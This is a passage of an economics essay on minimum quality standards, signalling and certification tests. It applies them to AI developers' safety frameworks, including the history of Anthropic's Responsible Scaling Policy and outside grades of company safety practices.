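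The proof depends on what growers would be willing to reveal about themselves. Suppose good oranges cost $6 a crate to grow and bad ones $4. The government offers $650 for 100 crates of good oranges, which leaves a good grower with $50. A bad grower who posed as a good one would make $250. To get him to reveal that his oranges are bad, the government has to offer him a better deal, such as $860 for 150 crates, which earns him $260. A good grower would lose $40 on that contract, so he does not take it, and the amount each grower produces now reveals his type.

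A floor would require the bad grower to produce nothing. But if the government pays him $260 to stay idle, the good grower will also claim to be bad and take the money, since $260 is more than $50. So no scheme can shut out bad growers alone, even if they grow what Chambers and Weiss call rotten fruit, which is worth less than it costs to grow.

In this market, good growers signal their quality by producing little. A floor that removed the larger contract would lead bad growers to take the smaller one too. Good growers could then no longer show their quality with a small harvest, and buyers would be worse informed. One objection is that a government unable to verify quality could not enforce a floor, so the result has little bearing on products that inspectors can test. The result matters more for AI developers if regulators, like customers, have trouble measuring how safe a system is.

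### A fixed supply of skill

Berk and van Binsbergen find that standards hurt customers even when they work as intended. In their model, some practitioners are charlatans, who know they lack the skill they sell. Customers see an imperfect indication of each practitioner's skill and pay less when a charlatan is more likely, so on average the price matches the quality they receive.

Suppose ten skilled practitioners and five charlatans offer a service. One customer values skilled service at $190, the next at $180, and so on in steps of $10. With 15 practitioners, the last customer served values skilled service at $50. He has a two-thirds chance of getting it, so the price is about $33. If the charlatans disappear, the price rises to $100. Certainty alone would have raised it only to $50, and the other $50 comes from less competition. Customers' total gain falls from $700 to $450, while practitioners'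 revenue doubles from $500 to $1,000.

The combined gain still rises in this example, from $1,200 to $1,450, because the real services now go to the customers who value them most. Berk and van Binsbergen find the same result when the government simply tells customers who the charlatans are. A minimum standard does worse because it also excludes some skilled people who appear unskilled. If an exam kept out all five charlatans but also three of the ten skilled practitioners, the combined gain would fall to $1,120 and customers would keep only $210.

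The crucial assumption is that no price, however high, produces more skilled people. In Leland's model, customers can gain because a higher price attracts better sellers. Berk and van Binsbergen (2017) argued in an earlier draft of *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions* that their assumption holds in the short run even in professions that people can learn, because training takes years. That may also be true of researchers who know how to make AI systems safe. Berk and van Binsbergen's model also requires customers to judge the risk correctly on average. Spence's buyers, who underrate differences in quality, would not demand a large enough discount from a seller who may be unskilled, and people outside the sale get no discount.

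### Staffing rules for American child care

Child care offers a way to test some of these ideas, because American states set different minimum standards for child care centres and change them at different times. In *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care*, Hotz and Xiao (2005) combined state rules with federal business censuses from 1987, 1992 and 1997. They used about 150,000 observations of centres and treated each zip code as a local market.

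States with strict rules may also have parents who want better care and can pay for it, so a simple comparison between states could mislead. Hotz and Xiao therefore tracked outcomes within states that changed their rules, allowing for nationwide trends. Only nine states changed their staffing rules for infants, and anything else that changed in those states at the same time could still distort the results.

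The average rule allowed about 4.4 infants per member of staff. Lowering that limit by one infant reduced the number of centres in an average market by between 9.2% and 10.8%, depending on the year. Requiring one more year of education from directors reduced the number by between 3.2% and 3.8%. Stricter staffing rules closed centres mainly in poorer areas. In the richest areas the estimated number of centres rose, perhaps because parents there would pay extra for care they could trust.

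The remaining centres did not hire more staff to make up the loss. Some children seem to have moved to family day care homes, where one person looks after a few children under looser rules. The number of homes did not rise, but the estimates imply that lowering the limit by one infant added about $1,800 to a home's annual revenue, roughly a fifth of the 1997 average. Hotz and Xiao cite several studies in which children learned more in centres than in family day care homes, so the rule may have harmed some of the children it was meant to protect.

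Hotz and Xiao measured quality by whether a national association for early childhood education had accredited a centre. Centres apply voluntarily, submit detailed information and are visited by an assessor, so accreditation is a costly signal as well as a measure of quality. Hotz and Xiao cite research by Xiao in which parents paid more for accredited centres, especially new ones that had no reputation yet. The accredited share of centres in the average market rose from 0.8% in 1987 to 9.4% in 1997.

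Hotz and Xiao estimate that allowing one fewer infant per staff member raised this share by about 4.2 percentage points, while requiring an extra year of education for directors lowered it by 1.7 points. The education effect nearly vanishes when they average the requirements for directors and teachers. A centre that has to pay for a better-qualified director may spend less on other staff, which could make accreditation harder to get.

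The staffing result fits poorly with the idea that a floor reduces signalling. Closures may explain part of it. If a tenth of centres closed and none of them was accredited, the accredited share would rise from 9.4% to 10.4% without any new accreditations, which is about one of the 4.2 points. Accreditation may also have become easier to obtain, since assessors look at staffing and the law had already forced centres to improve it. A third possibility is that good centres raised their quality further because the floor had brought their rivals closer. Uri Ronnen showed in 1991 that firms may do this because those that are too alike have to compete on price. Hotz and Xiao could not tell which of these mechanisms caused the rise.

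More accreditation may not be wasteful if accredited centres really are better. But Blau (2007), in *Unintended Consequences of Child Care Regulations*, found that tougher rules had little or no effect on the quality of care. He measured quality directly and compared rules for different age groups and jobs within the same state. His sample came from only four states, and accreditation concerns only the best centres, so both studies could be right. If they are, stricter staffing rules led more centres to become accredited while the care most children received hardly changed.

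Both studies concern rules about inputs. States count staff and check diplomas because they cannot easily measure how well a child is looked after. If a law required a set number of safety researchers at an AI developer, the developer could similarly comply by hiring people who contribute little.

### Firms that ignore the minimum

Many firms in these markets do not meet the minimum. In *Minimum quality standard regulation under imperfect quality observability*, Chen and Serfes (2011) cite a finding that about 20% of child care centres broke rules such as limits on group size, often by a wide margin. One study they cite found 27% non-compliance with California's minimum staffing standard for nursing homes in 2003, and another found that a third of homes fell short three years after the standard took effect.

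The threat of losing a licence may do little to change this. Berk and van Binsbergen report that American authorities revoked the licences of 290 out of 931,921 doctors in 2015. They also cite research in which 1% of doctors accounted for 32% of paid malpractice claims, though they suggest that some of these doctors may perform more difficult procedures. Spence thought the threat would be weakest where entry is easy and the licence belongs to a business, because the owner can close one company and open another.

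Nursing home inspectors visit about once a year, see only the conditions at that time, and reach different judgments from one team to another. In Chen and Serfes's model of this problem, a regulator measures the quality of two competing firms with some error and fines a firm in proportion to how far its measured quality falls below the standard. Improving quality by one point reduces a firm's expected fine by the fine per point times the chance that the regulator finds it below the standard.

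Suppose the standard is 80, the better firm's true quality is 82 and the worse firm's is 64. Measurement errors follow a typical pattern, running up to 20 points either way, with small errors more likely than large ones. The better firm then has a 40.5% chance of a fine and the worse firm a 98% chance. Raising the standard to 81 increases the better firm's chance to 45.1% and the worse firm's to only 98.9%. The stricter standard therefore gives the better firm much more reason to improve.

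Chen and Serfes find that a low standard narrows the quality gap between two firms, but raising an already demanding standard can widen it. Some customers then pay more for each unit of quality, and others stop buying. Evidence from nursing homes fits this pattern, since the largest improvements came from homes close to the standard, not from the worst ones. Customers in the model see quality perfectly, so neither firm needs to signal. If customers could not see quality, a wider gap would increase the reward for being recognised as the better firm, so that firm would spend more on signalling.

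## Compulsory insurance and certification pass marks

In Spence's labour market, a floor on quality reduced signalling because it made low types more productive. A legal minimum can also make it less wasteful to tell types apart, even if nobody's quality changes. Economists have found this effect in insurance, where the minimum is the amount of cover everyone must buy, and in certification, where it is the mark needed to pass a test.

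### Proving low risk by accepting poor cover

Insurance customers know how likely they are to have an accident, but insurers do not. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, showed that customers can show that they are low-risk by accepting a policy that covers only part of a loss. High-risk customers would give up more by accepting such a policy because they are more likely to need the money.

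Suppose each customer has $100,000 and would lose $75,000 in an accident. The chance of an accident is 25% for low-risk customers and 50% for high-risk ones. Insurers compete until they expect no profit, so a dollar of cover costs 25 cents if only low-risk customers buy it and 50 cents if only high-risk customers do. Suppose also that a customer's satisfaction is the square root of his income, which makes him willing to pay to avoid risk. For any risky position, there is then a guaranteed income he would like equally well.

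If insurers sold full cover at 25 cents, high-risk customers would buy it too and the insurers would lose money, so they sell full cover only at 50 cents. This leaves a high-risk customer with a certain $62,500. At 25 cents they sell no more than about $14,600 of cover, because a larger policy would tempt high-risk customers to pose as low-risk. A low-risk customer who buys this policy bears the other $60,400 of any loss. His position is worth about $78,500 to him, $2,700 less than with full cover at 25 cents.

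Rothschild and Stiglitz call this loss "completely dissipative", because high-risk customers gain nothing from it. It is the counterpart of useless education. *Adverse Selection in Insurance* (2023) points out that the amount of cover low-risk customers give up does not depend on how many high-risk customers there are.

### Basic cover for everyone

Charles Wilson in 1977, and Dahlby (1981) in *Adverse selection and Pareto improvements through compulsory insurance*, proposed a remedy in which the law makes everyone buy some basic cover at an average price and private insurers compete to sell additional cover. Attar, Mariotti and Salanié (2021), in *Regulating Insurance Markets*, credit both with showing that this can achieve the best outcome open to a government that cannot tell who is high-risk.

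Suppose one customer in five is high-risk, and everyone must buy $20,000 of cover at the average price of 30 cents per dollar, so each customer pays $6,000. The cover pays out an average of $10,000 to a high-risk customer and $5,000 to a low-risk one. On average, each high-risk customer therefore gains $4,000, which is funded by four low-risk customers losing $1,000 each.

High-risk customers then top up to full cover at 50 cents and keep $66,500. They now have less to gain from posing as low-risk, because the low-risk discount applies only to the top-up and the transfer has made it less costly to be recognised as high-risk. Insurers can therefore sell low-risk customers a top-up of about $8,200 at 25 cents without attracting high-risk ones. This brings a low-risk customer's total cover to $28,200, almost twice what he had. The reduced risk is worth about $1,200 to him and the transfer costs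 him $1,000, so he is about $200 better off.

| Rule | Low-risk customer's cover | Worth of low-risk customer's position | Worth of high-risk customer's position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No compulsory cover | $14,600 | $78,510 | $62,500 |
| $20,000 compulsory, a fifth of customers high-risk | $28,200 | $78,710 | $66,500 |
| $20,000 compulsory, half of customers high-risk | $28,400 | $77,180 | $65,000 |

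The transfer is worth paying only if few customers are high-risk. If half are, each low-risk customer pays $2,500 towards it and ends up about $1,300 worse off. With $20,000 of compulsory cover, low-risk customers gain only if fewer than about 24% of customers are high-risk.

A transfer would have the same effect on education. Suppose there are four high types for every low type in Spence's market, and each high type gives up 0.1 in wages so that each low type receives 0.4. The difference in pay falls from 1 to 0.5, so high types need only half as much education to distinguish themselves. Each pays 0.1 and saves 0.25 in education costs. Spence's tax on schooling, with its revenue shared among all workers, is a transfer of this kind.

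Wilson's own result applies to a market where everyone already holds the same policy. In his model this happens when high-risk customers are so rare that low-risk customers would rather subsidise them than accept poor cover. If one customer in ten is high-risk, everyone buys about $55,700 of cover at 27.5 cents. If the government then makes that policy compulsory and insurers sell top-ups, a high-risk customer gains about $310 and a low-risk one about $27. Finkelstein (2002), in *When Can Partial Public Insurance Produce Pareto Improvements?*, notes that both groups always gain from this starting point, but may or may not gain if they started with separate policies.

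### Several policies instead of compulsion

Finkelstein also argues that compulsion is not the source of the gain. Wilson assumed that customers could hold only one private policy, and the public scheme in effect let them hold a second. She shows that the outcome would be the same if the government merely offered the shared policy and withdrew it if it lost money.

An insurer could draw low-risk customers out of an optional shared policy by offering a private one that did not subsidise anyone. The shared policy would then have only high-risk customers, lose money and disappear. Those customers would move to the private policy and make it unprofitable too. An insurer who foresees this will not offer the private policy, so low-risk customers will stay in the shared one without compulsion. Rothschild and Stiglitz doubted that a single firm in a competitive market would think so far ahead. If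 they are right, compulsion matters because it keeps low-risk customers in the shared policy.

Finkelstein finds that if customers can hold several private policies, no government with the same information as the insurers could help either high-risk or low-risk customers without hurting the other group. In the example where one customer in five is high-risk, people would share a layer of about $23,000 of cover and buy separate top-ups without any law. A compulsory layer of $40,000 would give each high-risk customer more than $3,000 extra and cost each low-risk customer about $120.

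The number of policies people hold varies between markets. In 1996, only about 5% of American adults with private health insurance had more than one private plan, whereas over a quarter of older people with term life insurance held several policies. Finkelstein concludes that Wilson's argument could justify public health insurance but not public pensions.

Insurers in her model still have to know each customer's total cover, because otherwise high-risk customers could combine several small, cheap policies. Attar and colleagues study markets where neither insurers nor the government can see a customer's total cover. They recommend regulating prices by forbidding insurers to sell any contract at a loss, while letting customers choose how much cover to buy.

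### A minimum that customers can avoid

Setting a minimum level of insurance cover can do harm if people don't have to buy insurance. Finkelstein (2004), in *Minimum standards, insurance regulation and adverse selection*, studied Medigap policies, which pay some of the costs that Medicare, the American public health insurance for the elderly, leaves to patients. States set minimum benefits for individually bought policies, mostly in the early 1980s. In 1977, fewer than 7% of these policies would have met the standards. The share of elderly people with individual policies fell by 8 percentage points, or about a quarter, and Finkelstein found no sign that they obtained other cover instead.

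Low-risk customers signal by buying little insurance, so a minimum level of cover limits their signal, much as a legal maximum on education would. Suppose half the customers in the numerical example are high-risk and every policy on sale must cover at least $40,000. Low-risk customers then do best without insurance. Each is almost $2,000 worse off than with the small policy, and high-risk customers gain nothing because no low-risk customers are left to subsidise them.

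Finkelstein's data fit the idea that the standards stopped customers from separating by risk. Compared with employers' policies that the law did not cover, policies became more alike, and the price of generous ones rose relative to basic ones. She accepts that some people may have dropped out for simpler reasons, such as not wanting to pay for the extra benefits or mistakenly thinking that Medicare already provided them. In an earlier version, *Minimum Standards and Insurance Regulation* (2002), she judged the standards harmful on balance.

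### Sellers who choose their own test

*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) considers a seller who at first knows no more about his product's quality than buyers do. He privately chooses a test, sees the result and decides whether to publish it. Buyers learn which test he used only if he publishes the result. Some sellers have no result to publish, perhaps because testing is too expensive for them. Buyers cannot identify these sellers, so a seller whose product fails can withhold the result and appear to have none.

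Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100, and one seller in nine cannot test. If all the others use a test with a pass mark of $50, a product that passes sells for $75, the average value above that mark. A product without a result sells for $30, because four in five such products failed the test and are worth $25 on average, while the rest are untested and worth $50 on average.

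Each seller now has a reason to switch secretly to an easier test. With a pass mark of $50, his average price is $52.50. With a pass mark of $30, he has a 70% chance of passing and selling for $65. If he fails, he still gets $30, because buyers do not know that he failed an easier test. His average price rises to $54.50.

As more sellers do this, buyers take a missing result as a worse sign and pay less for products without one. The pass mark settles at $25, where a product without a result also sells for $25 and no seller can gain by changing his test. DeMarzo and colleagues prove more generally that sellers end up with the test that minimizes the price of a product without a result. They call this the minimum principle.

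The same principle explains why simple pass/fail tests tend to dominate. Suppose a more detailed test revealed each product's exact value. Sellers would publish every result above $25 and hide the rest, so products without a published result would still sell for $25. The extra detail would raise the price of some passing products and lower the price of others, leaving the average unchanged. If the detailed test costs even slightly more, or fails more often to produce a result, sellers choose pass/fail. Buyers then learn much less, since prices reflect only 37.5% of the variance in quality, compared with 75% under the detailed test.

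### Raising the pass mark

A pass mark of $25 is too low to be very informative. A product worth $26 passes and sells for $62.50, although its value is much closer to the $25 price of an untested product. If a regulator banned certificates with a pass mark below $50, prices would reflect 60% of the variation in quality. The most informative pass mark is about $54, at which a product that just passes is worth exactly halfway between the two prices. With a pass mark of $90, prices would reflect only 24% of the variation, because most good products would fail along with the bad ones.

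A higher pass mark can also reduce spending on tests. Suppose there are nine sellers, of whom one cannot test, seven can test for $5 each and one can test for $23. With a pass mark of $25, testing raises a seller's average price by about $28, so all eight who can test do so, at a total cost of $58. If the regulator raises the mark to $50, testing is worth at most $22.50 to a seller. The seller with the $23 test stops testing, and total spending falls to $35. Prices then reflect about 48% of the variation in quality, more than before.

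DeMarzo and colleagues prove that, when testing costs vary between sellers, there is almost always some higher minimum pass mark that both improves information and reduces the number of tests. A small increase hardly changes the price a seller gets without disclosing a test result, because sellers had already chosen the pass mark that made this price as low as possible. Few sellers therefore stop testing, while the certificate becomes noticeably more informative. The proof does not extend to large increases, which could lead too many sellers to stop testing.

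The result is also less certain if a single private company issues the certificates. Such a company would choose a higher pass mark than sellers would, but its fee would discourage some of them from testing. If a regulator raised the pass mark further, the company might raise its fee, which could cancel some of the gain in information.

With this kind of minimum, the law only restricts what a seller may present as a pass. It is not a floor on quality, since no product improves and sellers may still sell products that fail. It also does not require sellers to take a test.

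The tests are not signals in Spence's sense either, because the seller has no private knowledge to convey when he chooses one. DeMarzo and colleagues briefly consider sellers who have some private knowledge of their products, and find that those with good news may choose harder tests to distinguish themselves. They do not work out how a minimum pass mark would affect such sellers. A minimum might lead these sellers to choose even harder tests, as compulsory education led high types to raise their education from 1 unit to 1.4, and spending on tests could then rise.

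### Transfers and pass marks for AI developers

The insurance mechanism would work among AI developers only if all of them received, on equal terms, something that was worth more to the less safe developers and partly paid for by the safer ones. Compulsory liability insurance at a uniform premium would be one example, if insurers could sell additional cover at prices that reflected each developer's record. A developer would then lose less by being recognised as less safe, and a safer one could prove itself with a smaller display of safety.

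An ordinary minimum safety standard includes no such transfer. The less safe developers have the most work to do to comply, and if they also pay for it themselves, they have good reason to oppose or evade the law. A subsidy could make the law acceptable to them, but it might also encourage carelessness. Customers in the insurance example cannot change their chance of an accident, whereas a developer can choose how careful to be, and a uniform premium would not charge it more for taking less care. Safer developers would also be unlikely to gain from the subsidy unless the less safe ones were a small minority.

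Free access to good safety tools seems a more plausible benefit, because it would help less safe developers improve rather than pay them for being risky. Developers might even set up a shared fund for this voluntarily, as Finkelstein's argument about optional insurance suggests. But each would be tempted to let the others pay, and some would be reluctant to help a competitor. Overall, a transfer large enough to change developers' spending on display seems unlikely.

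A pass mark that the regulator controls is more plausible, and parts of the certification model fit AI quite well. A developer can test a system privately and keep quiet about a bad result. It may also be unsure how safe the system is before testing it, as Askell and colleagues pointed out. A regulator could forbid developers to say that a system had passed a safety test unless it had reached a certain mark. To do this, the regulator would not have to measure the safety of every system on the market.

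A legal minimum pass mark is more useful for AI than in the model, because large AI developers can presumably all afford to run tests. Buyers therefore have little reason to assume that a developer that reports no result has none. If every seller in the example could test at no cost, the pass mark that sellers chose would fall to zero, and buyers would learn nothing from the certificate because every product would pass. A legal minimum of $50 would then raise the share of quality variation that prices reflect from zero to 75%.

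The main obstacle for the regulator is finding a test that tracks real safety and that developers cannot pass merely by training their systems to do well on it. Such a test seems feasible for some narrow questions, such as whether a model's safeguards block a secret set of requests for help with making weapons. Testing for safety in general is much harder, because a system that passes may still be dangerous in ways that nobody thought to test.

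## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and voluntary competition in visible safety

AI developers write their own safety frameworks, much as sellers in the certification model choose their own pass marks. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy's history is a good place to look for wasteful signalling because Anthropic and its critics have written a lot about what it achieved and what went wrong.

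### From a promise to pause to a list of goals

The original policy was a set of if-then commitments. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the trained numbers that would let a thief run it. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause development or hold the model back. When it rewrote the policy, Anthropic (2026) said its original hopes had included making safeguards a condition of launching its own models and starting a "race to the top" in which rivals adopted similar policies.

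By Anthropic's account, both hopes partly came true. To comply with its own rules, it built classifiers, separate AI systems that block content about chemical and biological weapons, and activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) counts 11 other companies that have done so.

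Anthropic also loosened some of the policy's terms. At first it could relax its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In May 2025, the same month it activated the stricter safeguards, Anthropic stopped requiring them to protect its model weights from sophisticated insiders.

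Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, tests could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Second, it said that governments had acted slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. Third, it doubted that a company could achieve the strongest safeguards alone, and cited a report by the research organisation RAND that calls the highest level of security "currently not possible".

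These reasons rest on a collective action problem. If careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned many of the stronger ones it had planned into recommendations for the whole industry. It now publishes a roadmap of non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report on the overall danger from its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still commits the company to delaying a highly capable model if Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that the model is safe. A similar promise applies if every competitor at that level has strong protections.

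Critics objected less to the new policy than to the way Anthropic had presented the old one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the company broke promises people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, saying that Anthropic employees told Habryka more than a dozen times that the old policy was binding. Habryka nevertheless thinks it was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it.

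Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, reacted badly at first but came to see the change as better than keeping a pledge that nobody would honour. Chris Painter, director of the AI evaluator METR, liked the emphasis on reporting risks. But according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, he feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a series of rationalisations slowly erodes safety.

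### The pause pledge as a signal

A pledge to pause can identify careful developers only if it costs careless ones more. Suppose a developer that makes the pledge loses $2 billion by waiting if its model reaches a threshold before its safeguards are ready. A careful developer has a 20% chance of being unready, and a careless one has an 80% chance. The pledge then costs the careful developer $400 million on average and the careless one $1.6 billion. If a reputation for safety is worth $1 billion, only the careful developer will make the pledge.

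But each developer judges for itself whether its model has reached the threshold. If the careless developer finds an excuse not to honour the pledge nine times out of ten, its expected cost falls to $160 million, and it makes the pledge too. The pledge then costs the honest developer more than the careless one, whereas a useful signal would cost the honest developer less.

Anthropic seems to have felt this pressure. Williams and Freund report its argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since this could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic maintains that it applied the safeguards whenever it was unsure, but an outsider would have had trouble telling whether it did.

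The pledge was also easy to withdraw. A worker in Spence's market puts effort into education before the employer rewards it, and cannot get that effort back. A developer that promises to pause is rewarded first and has to pause later, if at all. By February 2026 people had already taken jobs at Anthropic, or stopped criticising it, partly because they believed the promise. Mowshowitz and Habryka both think the company benefited from this. The same people will presumably trust its next promise less. Losing that trust hurts a developer that expects to need their goodwill again much more than one that doesn't.

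Outsiders can check only part of what replaced the pledge. Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company has complied with the policy's main procedures, but not with the rest of the policy. Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it. Employees are better placed to check, since at least 200 of them must receive each report unredacted. A company's staff are probably a more demanding audience than its customers, because they may notice and leave if it misleads the public about safety.

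Admitting failure can also be a signal. Anthropic (2026), in its public log of changes to the policy, discloses that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of others. Such an admission does a developer little harm if the lapses are minor and a great deal if they are serious, so careful developers can make it more easily. But a dishonest developer could disclose only its minor lapses.

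Recruits and policymakers seem to matter most among those who reward visible safety. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said that its survey of AI companies was already affecting their internal discussions. Companies showed little interest at first, but five of the nine answered the latest survey. Tegmark has an obvious interest in presenting the survey as influential, and filling in a questionnaire takes little effort.

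### Kept promises and outside grades

The most thorough check on voluntary promises covers eight commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that 16 companies had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 54%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

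The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, citing a study of voluntary commitments, states that companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content. Developers who care mainly about appearances would behave like this, since outsiders can check for a watermark much more easily than they can inspect a company's security.

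There are more innocent explanations, though. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed, so a company that guarded its weights well but kept quiet about it, which can be sensible for security, would score zero. The commitment is also a poor fit for some of the 16 companies because they hardly develop models of their own. The scores measure visible compliance, and real compliance could be better or worse. They also don't show whether a company changed its behaviour because of the promise.

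*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave low scores to 12 companies' frameworks, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. For important decisions such as pausing development, many companies used phrases like "may consider", which leave them almost complete discretion.

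Stelling and colleagues graded only the documents, so these scores are weak evidence of what the companies do. They are better evidence about competition. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Copying a rival's paragraph is almost no burden to a company unless it expects to have to act on it. If developers were competing hard to have the most impressive framework, the median should have been much closer to 54%. Either the reward for a better framework is small, or developers worry that somebody will hold them to it.

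Stelling and colleagues suggest that the frameworks are better at helping companies manage their own risks than at helping outsiders hold them to account. Anthropic's experience with its classifiers fits this view. To the extent that a framework leads a company's staff to build better safeguards, the resources spent on it are not wasted, even if outsiders learn little from it.

The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic an overall C+ in July 2026, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. All three got their best grades, between B- and B+, for sharing information. They got their worst, none above D+, for existential safety, meaning their plans for keeping very advanced AI under control. They are apparently better at telling people about safety than at solving its hardest problem. This difference need not come from signalling, because disclosure is the easier task and nobody yet knows how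 to guarantee control of very advanced systems.

Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, objects that the index penalises companies that release their model weights openly and let customers add their own safety controls. These are reasons to treat the exact grades with caution, but they do not explain why Stelling and colleagues, using different criteria, also found the leading frameworks weak.

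### Whether visible safety pulls rivals up

Anthropic's case for a race to the top rests mainly on evidence that others imitated it. Other companies published frameworks after Anthropic did, some built similar classifiers against biological weapons, and legislators drew on the frameworks when they wrote the first AI safety laws. The classifiers are the strongest part of this evidence because they block dangerous requests whether or not they improve a company's reputation.

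It is difficult to tell how much of the imitation came from competition. Stelling and colleagues say the 12 frameworks they studied date from after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, where governments obtained safety commitments from leading companies. Some developers may have been responding to governments more than to Anthropic. Others may have built classifiers because their own models had become dangerous enough to need them.

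Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accepts that competition can improve safety. When a model is unreliable, customers complain and the developer hurries to fix it, and once one company finds a solution, its rivals have to follow. But he objects that pressure to be safer does not ensure that everyone acts safely. He calls this the adoption problem, because every relevant developer has to adopt safe enough practices and some will be slow or refuse. Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic. Adler concludes that a race to the top also needs a minimum standard that rises over time.

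In Spence's education market, more able workers who compete to stand out do nothing to make less able workers more productive. The Future of Life Institute's results suggest a similar pattern among AI developers. Its reviewers gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades, and were still urging Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai to publish a full safety framework almost three years after Anthropic published its first. If the main danger is a catastrophe that any one of several developers could cause, improvements by the safest developers provide only limited protection.

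Anthropic has never claimed that competition would be enough, and its current policy includes a mechanism that Spence's market lacks. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, provided it could do so at similar cost. Publicizing a safeguard can therefore do some good beyond any benefit to the company that publicizes it, because rivals cannot copy a safeguard they don't know about. Williams and Freund would like other companies to make the same promise.

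Imitation can also weaken safety commitments. In several of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read, companies measure risk relative to competitors, so one company can cite another's retreat to justify its own. Williams and Freund worried that rivals would use Anthropic's revision to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything in return. By July 2026, three other leading developers had also retreated from their pause pledges, but it is unclear whether they were following Anthropic or reacting to the same commercial pressure.

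### When reports become cheap to write

A long, careful safety report used to show at least that a company employed people with the time and knowledge to write one. AI can now do much of that work. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models what happens to a signal when senders can buy such help. Its main example is a job applicant's cover letter, and its crucial assumption is that weaker applicants save more effort with AI than stronger ones do.

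In Spence's market, a unit of the signal originally cost low types 1 and high types 0.5, so high types distinguished themselves by buying one unit for 0.5. Suppose AI makes pages cheaper to write, cutting the cost of a unit to 0.4 for low types and 0.3 for high types. For a reward of 1, low types would now imitate any signal of up to 2.5 units. High types therefore have to buy 2.5 units, which costs them 0.75 in total, 50% more than before.

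If AI had cut both costs in the same proportion, spending would not have changed, just as it does not change when education becomes uniformly harder. If AI made the costs equal, readers could learn no more about a developer from a long report than buyers can learn about a used car from its polish. Developers might then stop writing long reports, which would save effort but leave everyone less well informed. In Vaccari's model, both types can also send the same signal when the cost of standing out exceeds the benefit.

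Some evidence of this comes from hiring. Vaccari cites two 2025 studies that found written applications had become less informative. In one of them, employers began to rely more on work histories. Another study he cites found that AI improved weaker applicants' cover letters the most. Nobody appears to have run a similar study on safety reports.

Two differences make the comparison less gloomy. In Vaccari's model, a cover letter serves only to impress, whereas preparing a safety report can reveal faults. AI could also help a small, careful developer that could not previously afford a thorough report. Polished prose will probably stop counting for much, and readers will look for evidence that a developer can't produce just by writing. Vaccari calls this a hard signal and gives the example of a supervised work trial. The closest equivalent for an AI developer is a test that an outsider runs.

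In his model, requiring a minimum amount of hard evidence can leave the receiver less well informed, because a monopoly seller of AI tools may respond by redesigning its product to suit weaker applicants. This result probably does not apply to leading AI developers, since they can write their reports with their own AI models.

### What the displays cost and what they add

There seems to be no reliable public figure for what any leading developer spends on safety, let alone for the share it spends on appearing safe. None of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators measures total spending. Anthropic says only that the cost of its stricter safeguards is reasonable. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staff or investment for its roadmap goals, which would at least give outsiders a figure to track.

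Without such figures, we can only sort the displays roughly. In Spence's market with an external benefit, cutting a signal was a gain only if its safety benefit to third parties, b, was less than its cost to the sender.

| Display | Cost to the developer | Safety it adds | Likely effect of cutting it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifiers against weapons requests | Research and running costs | High, because they block dangerous content directly | A loss |
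| Rewards for finding flaws in safeguards | Payments and staff time | High, if engineers fix the flaws | A loss |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Anything from a few staff hours to a long laboratory trial | High if the result triggers a safeguard, low if it changes nothing | Depends on the test |
| Risk Reports and model reports | Mostly staff time | Moderate, because writing them can expose gaps | Small either way |
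| Text of a safety framework | Very little, unless the company follows it | Little, unless the company follows it | Hardly any saving |
| Pledge to pause | Nothing until a threshold arrives | High if the company keeps it, none otherwise | No saving until a threshold arrives |

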